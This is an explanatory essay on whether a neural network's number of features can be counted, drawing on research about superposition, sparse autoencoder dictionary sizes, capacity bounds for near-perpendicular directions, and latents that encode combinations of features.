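# Is the number of features in a neural network well defined?

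## What would it mean to count a network's features?

The number of features in a neural network is the number of distinct properties of the input that the network represents in its internal activity. A language model, for example, may have one feature for Arabic script, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for mistakes in computer code. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have not agreed on the total for any large model, or on whether a correct total exists. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, were unsure that there is a single correct set of units to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that the set is unique if a common assumption about how networks store information holds in a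 strict form and the inputs are varied enough. They also reported experiments that fit the assumption. The size of the set remains unknown, but they expect it to be very large.

The count matters for AI safety. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed listing all of a model's features as a step towards showing that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Such a list can be complete only if the model has a definite set of features. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* ties this strategy to a strong claim about features that is probably untrue.

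### Activation vectors and directions

When a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token (a word or part of a word). A vector of *d* numbers is a point in *d*-dimensional space, and in large models *d* is typically in the thousands.

Researchers mostly can't find features by looking at the separate numbers, which in many layers are the outputs of single artificial neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have had more success looking for features in directions, which combine many neurons. In a famous early case, taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gave roughly the vector for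 "queen", as if gender were a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. It is the claim that an activation vector *x* is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present:

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $z_i is its strength on this input, and *M* is the total number of features. The dispute is about *M*. For a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, Peng and colleagues would expect non-zero strengths for tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England, a decisive victory and a few more things. Nearly all the other strengths would be zero. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. Checking the equation therefore requires some prior idea of what the features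 are.

*M* can exceed *d* only because the directions don't have to be perpendicular to one another. A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are almost perpendicular. A network can use these directions for features, but the features then interfere slightly, meaning that when one is active, others appear faintly active too. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, because it rarely occurs between features that are rarely present.

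Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a tiny network that had to store five features in a layer of two numbers. They kept the layer the same size and varied how often the features were present. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

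### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real language model nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activation vectors out of a long list of directions, using only a few for each vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used a standard version. Its first half, the encoder, computes a strength for each of *F* units:

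$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

Each unit is a latent. Its row of weights $W^{enc}_i$ works as a detector: the more closely the activation vector matches the row, the larger the result. The ReLU function turns every negative result into zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the latents that are on:

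$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of activation vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to how strongly each latent is on. The penalty multiplies each latent's strength by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without turning any latents off. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the researcher will give up for sparsity. Some variants replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many latents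 can be on at once.

An SAE usually has many more latents than the activation vector has numbers, so infinitely many combinations of latents would rebuild the same vector equally well. Besides keeping the description tidy, the penalty singles out one of these combinations by favoring those that use few latents.

The upper limit of the sum, *F*, is the dictionary size. The researcher sets it before training, and the objective has no term that rewards choosing the correct value.

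### Dictionary size, alive latents and the network's own features

People use "number of features" for three different numbers, and published work on Claude 3 Sonnet makes them easy to tell apart. Claude 3 Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized production model in 2024. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on activation vectors from halfway through the model. They then ran each SAE over ten million tokens and called a latent dead if it never fired.

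| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The researchers picked the three dictionary sizes, all powers of two, and their computing budget limited how large they could go. The sizes therefore don't measure anything about Claude. But Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call the latents "features", so a report of "34 million features" sounds like a finding about the model when the number is only the chosen dictionary size.

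The number of alive latents looks more like a measurement, because training could have used all 33.5 million latents in the largest dictionary but used only about 12 million. However, the table is evidence against treating 12 million as the number of features in the model, since the alive total rose more than tenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest while the model stayed the same. The training procedure may also affect the total. Templeton and colleagues expected better procedures to leave fewer latents dead, and Bricken and colleagues had already revived dead latents by periodically resetting them to match activation vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

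The number of latents counted as alive depends on how many tokens are sampled, as well as on the dictionary size and the training recipe. A latent that fires only on a concept found once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of ten million, so it would almost certainly be counted as dead.

The remaining quantity is *M*, the number of features that the network itself has. Templeton and colleagues argued that *M* is larger than any of their dictionaries. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, and tens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They took this to suggest that the model contains many more features than they had found. The reconstructions are less direct evidence for the same conclusion. With fewer than 300 latents active per token, the SAEs accounted for at least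 65% of the variance in the activation vectors, so they could be missing a good deal of structure.

But Templeton and colleagues themselves describe a gap in the borough argument. An SAE can still reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, a latent for large cities that are not capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together identify New York City. The SAE may have failed to find features for the missing boroughs, or the model may have no separate features for them and represent each as a combination of broader ones. Which of these is true depends on what counts as a feature.

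### What is a feature?

Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and were not fully happy with any of them. Each leads to a different sort of count.

On the most permissive definition, a feature is any function of the input, so there are infinitely many. Even if we count only yes-or-no functions on a fixed collection of *N* texts, there are $2^N$, which for 300 texts is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The count is also the same for every network, so it carries no information about the one under study. Elhage and colleagues objected that this definition can't separate features from mixtures of features. "Cat" and "car" seem to be features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" seem to be mixtures, but all four are functions of the input. Restricting the definition to functions that someone could read off the activation vector doesn't help much,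 because anyone who can read off "cat" and "car" can also read off their sum.

Another option is to define features as properties humans can understand. This gives a finite number at any given time, but the number depends partly on what people understand. AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, may rely on some chemical structure that no chemist has yet described. By this definition, that structure would not be a feature today but would become one when somebody worked it out, even though the network had not changed.

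Elhage and colleagues wrote with a different definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Capable vision networks repeatedly develop curve detectors, so "curve" is a feature, even in smaller networks where it has to share neurons with other features. This definition could give a whole number that does not depend on human understanding. But that number would count the properties that large networks single out when trained on some kind of data, and one would still have to determine which of them a particular smaller network represents. Elhage and colleagues admitted that the definition is slightly circular and warned against settling on any definition too early.

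Later work at Anthropic casts some doubt on this definition. Bricken and colleagues tried to build networks without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but the neurons still responded to several unrelated things. They explained why with a small calculation. Suppose there are four equally common features, A to D, exactly one of which is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. The network has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds only to A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. A network might therefore keep sharing neurons however large it becomes, as long as there are more useful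 features than neurons, and then no network would be "sufficiently large". Although this extrapolates from a one-neuron example, it makes the definition hard to use for counting features.

Terminology has not settled since. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that researchers use "feature" for individual neurons, for linear directions and for the components of circuits, which are subnetworks that carry out some task. It attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a confusion between two things that philosophers have long had separate terms for. "Feature" sometimes means the vehicle of a representation (a neuron or direction inside the network) and sometimes its content (what the vehicle stands for, such as a curve or the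 Golden Gate Bridge).

Vehicles and contents need not match one to one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a vehicle, a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. It warns that any structure a researcher identifies may be only one of many the model has for the same concept, so counting concepts and counting structures could give quite different totals. It is clearest to reserve "feature" for the property of the input and to treat a latent as a candidate feature.

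### What a well-defined count needs

Counting features is easy in one setting, the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Each input is a list of, say, 20 numbers, and each number is a feature by definition. The network compresses the list into 5 numbers by multiplying it by a matrix *W*, and is trained to rebuild the list from them. Each feature has its own column in *W*, and the column's length shows whether the network has kept the feature or dropped it. The number of features in the network is then the number of columns whose length is not close to zero.

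This works because the researchers had fixed four things in advance:

- the unit (one position in the input list)
- a rule for when two units are the same (they occupy the same position)
- the domain of inputs (the artificial data they generated)
- a tolerance for error (how long a column must be before it counts)

With a trained language model, somebody has to choose all four.

Choosing a unit is difficult even for simple properties. In one dictionary of 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script that did not fire on the Arabic prefix meaning "the". A second Arabic-script latent fired in exactly those places, and a third fired on the first token of characters that take two tokens. These might count as one feature if the unit is a property, but they are at least three if the unit is a latent.

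The rule for when two features count as the same is also a choice. Bricken and colleagues checked whether latents from two separately trained networks fired on the same tokens and whether they pushed predictions in the same direction. One pair of latents fired on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE in citations. Their activity had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation between their effects on predictions was negative. Bricken and colleagues offered the sensible explanation that only the effect on the full stop after the abbreviation matters and the rest is noise, and they treated activity as a good enough guide to sameness. A researcher who required matching effects would have counted the pair as two features instead of one.

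Leask and colleagues used a third rule, based on the angle between decoder directions. They treated a latent as having a counterpart in a smaller SAE if the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) exceeded 0.7 for the language model GPT-2, or 0.4 for Google's Gemma 2. They chose these thresholds from exploratory analysis of the same SAEs. With a higher threshold, more latents count as new.

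Domain and tolerance are easiest to see in a worked example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field. Take two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and each present independently with probability *p*. A layer with a single number stores them as their difference:

$$h = f_1 - f_2$$

We can read the two features back by treating a positive *h* as a sign of the first and a negative *h* as a sign of the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, and it recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variance of each feature. Suppose we count a feature only if we lose at most 10% of its variance. If each feature is present on at most one input in eleven, the layer holds two features. If each is present on one input in five, the loss is 25%, and the same weights hold zero features.

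The count also depends on how the features are read. The best linear readout of *h* recovers half the variance whatever *p* is, so at a 10% tolerance it never finds either feature. Shi and colleagues conclude that two claims about recovered features are comparable only if they use the same distribution of features, the same standard of accuracy and the same class of decoder. A more powerful decoder is not necessarily better. Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger methods partly because they worried that a strong enough method would recover information from the activation vectors that the network itself cannot use.

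Leask and colleagues ask for more than a well-defined count. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to divide into smaller units. A researcher can test for these properties only after making the four choices above. The researcher could make all four and get a definite count, yet find that slightly different choices give another count that is equally justified.

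Williams and colleagues suggest judging a decomposition of a network by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Biologists similarly study organs, cells or molecules without assuming that one of these gives the true number of parts in an animal. The paper calls the idea of one true decomposition an unexamined assumption, which fairly describes how the field has often talked. Networks could still have a privileged level of decomposition, and whether they do is partly an empirical question.

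### The conjecture of "true features"

The current dispute goes back to Bricken and colleagues in October 2023. They studied a one-layer language model whose middle layer had 512 neurons, and trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They found no obvious best size. They had hoped to identify the best decomposition as the one that needed the least total information to describe both the autoencoder and the data, but this measure did not track how interpretable or sparse the latents were. They instead relied on a mixture of inspection by eye, reconstruction error, how often latents fired, and experience with toy models where they knew the answer.

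As the dictionaries grew, broad latents split into several narrower ones, which the researchers called feature splitting. To explain this, they conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that the method would return if the dictionary had no size limit. On this view, many of the true features sit in tight clusters, and a dictionary too small to list them all returns coarser latents that cover roughly the same features. If so, getting the number right matters less than it seems, because a small dictionary still gives a usable summary.

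They were more doubtful in their closing discussion, where they suggested that some features might be continuous, with values forming a curve or surface in activation space. Some of these shapes can't be described uniquely by a finite number of separate directions, so finding the correct number "may not be well-posed". In other versions of the theory, a true number exists, but missing it does little harm because the method will "fail gracefully" and show the true features at a coarser or finer resolution. They took no position on whether a model is in some deep sense composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it significant that similar latents appeared in separately trained networks.

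If there is a finite set of true features, enlarging the dictionary should eventually stop revealing new ones, whereas a continuous feature could keep splitting into more latents however large the dictionary gets. Bricken and colleagues still saw latents split as their dictionaries grew, and suggested that continuous features might be the reason.

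## Does the width of a layer fix how many features it holds?

Because of superposition, a layer of *d* numbers can hold more than *d* features. The limit depends mainly on how much overlap between directions the network can tolerate and how many features are active at once. For a layer of ordinary width, small changes in either can raise the limit from a few thousand features to too many to list.

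### How many nearly perpendicular directions fit

The standard estimate uses random directions. Build each direction from *d* coin flips, writing $+1/\sqrt{d}$ for heads and $-1/\sqrt{d}$ for tails, so that its length is exactly 1. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Here it is an average of *d* terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of this kind, gives for any one pair

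$$P(|a_i \cdot a_j| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

*M* directions form fewer than $M^2/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most the sum of the chances for all the pairs, which is less than $M^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. This stays at or below 1 as long as

$$M \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

so a set of that many directions must exist. With a tenth as many, a random draw succeeds at least 99% of the time.

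For a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 28,000 directions if the allowed overlap is 0.1 and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ if it is 0.2. Doubling the width while keeping the overlap at 0.1 gives about 780 million. The allowed overlap has a larger effect than the width because it is squared in the exponent.

These numbers are lower bounds, so more directions may fit. At an overlap of 0.05, the formula gives only 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones fit. Upper bounds exist for very small overlaps. Shi and colleagues review one, the Welch bound, which at this width allows at most about 6,900 directions if no two overlap by more than 0.01. Above an overlap of about 0.016 ($1/\sqrt{d}$), it sets no limit.

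Nobody knows how much overlap a real model tolerates between its features. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated it from the vectors models assign to the tokens in their vocabulary. Most pairs of tokens have almost perpendicular vectors, while related ones such as "cat" and "cats" overlap more. Guha treated overlap as accidental up to two standard deviations above the average, and as meaningful beyond that. For Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with a width of 4,096, this gave a tolerance of 0.0645.

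A textbook formula then gives about 8 directions, or 277 if its constant is fitted to simulated random vectors. Both numbers are far below the 32,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary alone. Guha concluded that training packs directions better than chance does, and simulated this by using gradient descent to push vectors apart. A formula fitted to the results gives about 40 million directions.

The estimate of 40 million is uncertain because it extrapolates more than a thousandfold from simulations of at most 32,000 vectors. A simpler formula that Guha fitted to the same data, with a typical error of 8% instead of 5%, gives about 2 billion for Llama 2 7B. The comparison with the vocabulary also has a problem, because the formulas require every pair of vectors to stay below the tolerance, but the tolerance was defined so that some pairs of tokens lie above it. Guha calls the absolute values unreliable,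 mainly because they are very sensitive to the tolerance, and treats the step from token vectors to features as a hypothesis.

### Reading several features at once

Interference from active features adds up, so limiting the overlap between each pair of directions isn't enough. If every pair overlaps by 0.1, ten other active features can together produce interference of 1, as large as the signal from a fully present feature.

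Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how much width this costs. (The same three researchers proved the uniqueness theorem for atomic features.) They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that researchers had often treated as one. Linear representation is the familiar sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature *i* has a probe, a vector $b_i$ that recovers its strength $z_i$ from the activation vector *x* by a simple dot product:

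$$|b_i \cdot x - z_i| < \varepsilon$$

Accessibility matters to the network itself, since a neuron in the next layer starts by taking just such a dot product.

Suppose there are *M* features, with at most *k* active on any input and strengths between −1 and 1. If features only have to be represented linearly, and the decoder can use any method, a width of order $k \log(M/k)$ is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder searches the combinations of features that would produce the activation vector for the one with the smallest total absolute strength, which a single layer of neurons can't do.

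If the features must also be linearly accessible, the required width grows roughly with the square of *k*. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order $k^2 \log M$ is enough and that one of order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

is necessary, provided *M* is large enough compared with *k*. The first half of the proof reuses the estimate for random directions. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, then *k* active features can't add up to an error above $\varepsilon$.

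The second half has to rule out every cleverer arrangement, including those in which a feature's probe points in a different direction from the feature itself. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Write the overlap of every probe with every feature direction in an *M* by *M* matrix. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, so that each probe detects its own feature.
2. All the vectors have only *d* numbers, so the matrix has rank at most *d*. By a theorem of the mathematician Noga Alon, a matrix of such low rank can't have tiny entries everywhere off the diagonal. Some probe must therefore pick up some other feature.
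3. The same is true of every sufficiently large subset of the features, so interfering pairs are everywhere. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of connected points, then implies that at least one probe picks up 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of those push the reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly those *k* are active, the error exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Garg and colleagues also showed that the lower bound still holds if each probe is followed by a threshold or a ReLU and only has to detect whether a feature is present. So the ReLU in a standard SAE encoder doesn't avoid the bound.

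The bounds allow a lot of superposition, because for a fixed *k* the number of accessible features grows exponentially with width. But doubling the number of active features takes about four times the width.

Garg and colleagues also constructed sets of features whose directions are all nearly parallel, yet every feature can be read accurately. They added one large shared component to all the feature directions and a different one to all the probes, so that the shared parts barely interact. Counting features as the same when their directions nearly match, much as Leask and colleagues did with latents, would merge the whole set into one. The construction needs long vectors, because if features and probes all have length close to 1, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

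### Worst cases and typical cases

These bounds require the readout to work for every possible combination of *k* features, including the one that interferes most. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked for less. Choose one combination of active features, draw all the feature directions at random, and require the readout to be accurate with probability $1-\delta$. Without noise, it is enough that

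$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2M}{\delta}$$

The width now grows in proportion to *k* instead of *k*², because interference from different features is as likely to be positive as negative, so most of it cancels.

The difference is very large in practice. The table applies both guarantees to a layer of width 4,096. It allows errors of up to 0.5, the limit for telling a fully present feature from an absent one, and a 1% chance of failure in the typical case. "No gain" means the formula guarantees no more than the 4,096 features that perpendicular directions can already hold.

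| Features active at once | Guaranteed for every combination (Garg and colleagues) | Guaranteed for a given combination (Vompa) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28,000 | $10^{42}$ |
| 10 | no gain | $9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| 20 | no gain | 700 million |
| 40 | no gain | no gain |

Both columns give lower limits on how many features fit, and better arrangements might hold more. Still, the number of active features matters a great deal. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had up to about 300 latents active per token. If 300 were also the number of active features, Vompa's formula would require a width of about 46,000 to guarantee that a million features fit.

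Vompa's result assumes that feature directions are random and independent, which may not be true in trained networks. Features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", may have similar directions. Vompa calls the link to real language models speculative.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found the same difference between typical and worst cases in a harder task, where the next layer must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. A width of order $k \log M$ is enough for random combinations, but a combination chosen after seeing the directions can require a width of order $k^2 \log M$.

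Li and colleagues also found that the required width depends on how success is defined. One can require the expected number of wrong outputs to approach zero, or only require that all outputs are very probably correct. One can also fix each neuron's threshold halfway between the two answers or tune it. When features vastly outnumber the active ones, the strictest of the four combinations needs eight times the width of the most lenient. Because the required width grows with the logarithm of the number of features, eight times the width corresponds to the eighth power of the number of features. By this scaling, a layer that can handle 1,000 features by the strictest standard can handle $10^{24}$ by the most lenient. Li and colleagues leave open whether learned or carefully designed directions could need even less width than random ones.

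### Rules of thumb

Informal estimates skip most of this and start from the size of the model. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a width of 8,192, which was one outside guess in 2024 at the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Three simple rules give very different totals:

| Rule | Calculation | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters divided by width | 70 billion ÷ 8,192 | 8.5 million |
| Width squared | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67 million |
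| Memorised information | 6 billion bits ÷ 12 bits per feature | 500 million |

Dividing a model's parameter count by its width assumes that a dictionary of features should have about as many parameters as the model, with one direction of 8,192 numbers per feature. The result is more a suggested size for the SAE than an estimate of how many features the model contains. An SAE also has a separate encoder vector for each latent, and counting those would halve the resulting number of features.

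According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that networks can compute with a number of superposed features close to the square of their width. But that result concerns computing new features from old ones. Storing features takes much less width. Shi and colleagues report that the width needed can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of features, so a layer can store more features than the square of its width.

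The estimate from memorised information depends on two guesses, the 6 billion bits and the 12 bits per feature. At 24 bits per feature, it falls to 250 million features. The estimate also assumes that a model's knowledge divides neatly into features of equal size, which is part of the dispute.

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million latents, which is well within this range. But the highest estimate is nearly sixty times the lowest, so this is weak support for the dictionary's size.

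### Room for features and features in use

Even if we knew a layer's exact capacity, we would not know how many features a trained network has. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the input text alone, and they stress that features "can exist independently of any language model". The number of features, *M*, is therefore an input to their theorems. The theorems give the width a layer needs to store a given list of features, but we can't use them to determine which list, if any, a particular model has stored.

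A network may also have little use for as many features as a layer could store. Garg and colleagues point out that each neuron in the next layer can apply only one probe, so that layer applies far fewer probes than the number of features that could be stored. They take this as a sign that layers do more than pick out individual features. How several layers divide the computation is still poorly understood.

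Capacity limits how many features a layer could store under stated conditions, but how many it actually stores depends on training. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the number of stored features changed with the data while the width stayed the same.

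## Does the sparsity penalty decide how many features are found?

Capacity doesn't determine the number of features, so researchers have to look for the features themselves, usually with SAEs. But the sparsity penalty may select a description in terms of combinations of features, which far outnumber the features themselves.

### Six latents or nine

Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that represents coloured shapes. Every input has one of three colours (red, green or blue) and one of three shapes (circle, square or triangle), which makes nine possible inputs. Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, and all six directions are perpendicular. The activation vector for a blue square is the sum of two of them:

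$$x = a_{blue} + a_{square}$$

An SAE can rebuild all nine vectors without error in two ways. With six latents, one for each colour and each shape, a blue square turns on two of them, each at strength 1. With nine latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, it turns on only the "blue square" latent. That latent points halfway between the blue and square directions, and its strength is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, the length of *x*.

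An ordinary SAE encoder can compute the nine-latent code. The dot product of *x* with $a_{blue} + a_{square}$ is 2 for a blue square, 1 for an input that is blue or square but not both, and 0 for anything else. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU gives 1 for blue squares and 0 for all other inputs.

Researchers measure sparsity in two main ways. L0 is the average number of latents active per input, and L1 is the sum of their activation strengths when all decoder directions have length 1.

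| Code | Latents | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per colour or shape | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent per combination | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Both codes have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the nine-latent code on both measures. Reducing $\lambda$ shrinks the difference but doesn't reverse it. An SAE with room for nine latents could therefore end up using all nine, although the network has six features by construction.

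This can happen even when the directions aren't perpendicular. The L1 penalty for rebuilding two features separately is the sum of their lengths, while the penalty for rebuilding them together is the length of their sum, which is never greater.

With more attributes, the gap becomes enormous. Suppose the inputs are objects with five attributes, each of which has ten possible values:

| Code | Latents | L0 | L1 |
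|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Two pairs of attributes merged, one attribute separate | 210 | 3 | 3.83 |
| Three attributes merged, the other two merged | 1,100 | 2 | 3.15 |
| One latent per complete combination | 100,000 | 1 | 2.24 |

All four codes are exact, and the penalty falls at every step. The number of latents could grow with the dictionary size up to 100,000 for a network with 50 features.

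*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) found the same tendency for data of any kind. Widening the dictionary refines the latents until every direction in which some activation vector points has its own latent. The analysis covers dictionaries of at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents for *N* activation vectors, which Dorrell calls unrealistic. A million vectors would require about 500 billion latents. Dorrell also showed that in a dictionary of fixed size, independent features and exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", can be stable solutions, meaning that no small change to the latents improves the objective.

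Latents for combinations also have less of an advantage when strengths vary. If the square is only half as strong as the blue, the "blue square" latent points in slightly the wrong direction and recovers only 90% of the vector's squared length. The six-latent code is still exact, so it now has the lower loss if the penalty is weak enough. A bigger dictionary could restore the advantage of combinations with a separate latent for each ratio of blue to square.

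Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem requires inputs with this kind of variety, describe another pressure against combinations. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", but to describe a tree on its own, they would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree" instead of "tree". The coloured shapes lack this pressure because no colour ever appears without a shape. The argument also depends on a limited vocabulary. If there is room for "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", one word is always enough, and a penalty on the number of words used favours having all three.

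### A hundred latents for "the"

SAEs trained on real language models contain latents that look like combinations. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Giving each pairing of word and context its own latent is called a local code. Smaller dictionaries often had a compositional code, with separate latents for the word and for the context. Bricken and colleagues had not expected a local code and suspected that the L1 penalty was partly responsible, since local codes are sparser.

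They still thought some of these latents were probably real. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and in their one-layer model each feature adds a roughly fixed pattern of scores. If the model represented "the" and physics separately, its scores would be the sum of two patterns, one raising tokens that often follow "the" and the other raising tokens common in physics. It could not give an extra boost to tokens that are likely only when both conditions hold. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics could, which would make the model's predictions sharper.

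The latents do have different effects on predictions. One for "the" in machine learning text raises the scores of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra and topology raises "quotient" and "subgroup". But separate features for "the" and for machine learning, added together, would also raise "dataset" and "classifier". A better test would be whether the combined latent's effect differs from the sum of the word's effect and the context's effect. The argument is also weaker for deeper models, where one layer can represent the word and the context separately and a later layer can combine them.

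Even if the local code is real, researchers could count the same hundred latents as a hundred features or as one family. Bricken and colleagues suggest that researchers might treat such latents as a single family with two parameters, the token and the context.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues also tested whether latents are combinations of something simpler. They trained a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. For the coloured shapes, a meta-SAE with six meta-latents could rebuild all nine combinations from three colours and three shapes.

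On GPT-2, the meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To check whether such breakdowns made sense, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

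A latent can therefore have a simple description and still be divisible. But the experiment doesn't establish that "scientist" is atomic and "Einstein" is not. The meta-SAE had only one meta-latent for every 21 latents, so it had to reuse directions. With nine meta-latents for the nine coloured shapes, a meta-SAE could give each combination its own meta-latent, and a sparsity penalty would favour this.

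The unexplained 45% of the variance may include what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists, whereas a blue square in the example is nothing more than blue plus square. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, accepts that Einstein may still deserve his own latent. The shared components may also have another cause. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features have similar directions because they have similar effects on the model's output. A meta-SAE would find a shared component in such features even if the network never built one feature from the other.

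How far latents break down also depends on how researchers train the SAE. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared standard SAEs with SAEs whose latents are arranged in nested groups, where the smaller groups must reconstruct the activation vectors on their own. In the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the standard SAEs and 42% in those of the nested SAEs.

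Levinson trained an SAE and a meta-SAE together, penalising the main SAE for any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild. On GPT-2 Large, the penalty reduced the average correlation between the firing of different latents by 7.5% and raised an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but it also increased reconstruction error by 9%. A penalty about three times as strong made the correlations higher than they were with no penalty.

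Levinson fixed the dictionary size in advance, at 20,480 latents for GPT-2 Large, so the method could not show the total number of features. Discouraging combinations did not always reduce the number of latents per word. The ordinary SAE had one latent for "let", while the SAE that discouraged combinations had separate latents for suggestions ("Let's go"), changes of topic ("Let me now turn to") and permission.

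### How many latents should be active?

Many SAEs use a fixed L0 instead of a sparsity penalty. For the coloured shapes, a limit of two active latents removes the nine-latent code's advantage over the six-latent code, because both are exact and stay within the limit. A limit of one rules out the six-latent code. The researcher therefore has to know that two is the right limit.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the effect of setting the wrong limit in *Sparse but Wrong*. They generated artificial activation vectors from 50 features with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 features present in each vector, and trained SAEs on them with different values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. At 18, many latents were correct but others mixed several features. At 5, every latent was a mixture. A dictionary can therefore have the right number of latents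 even if none of them matches a feature.

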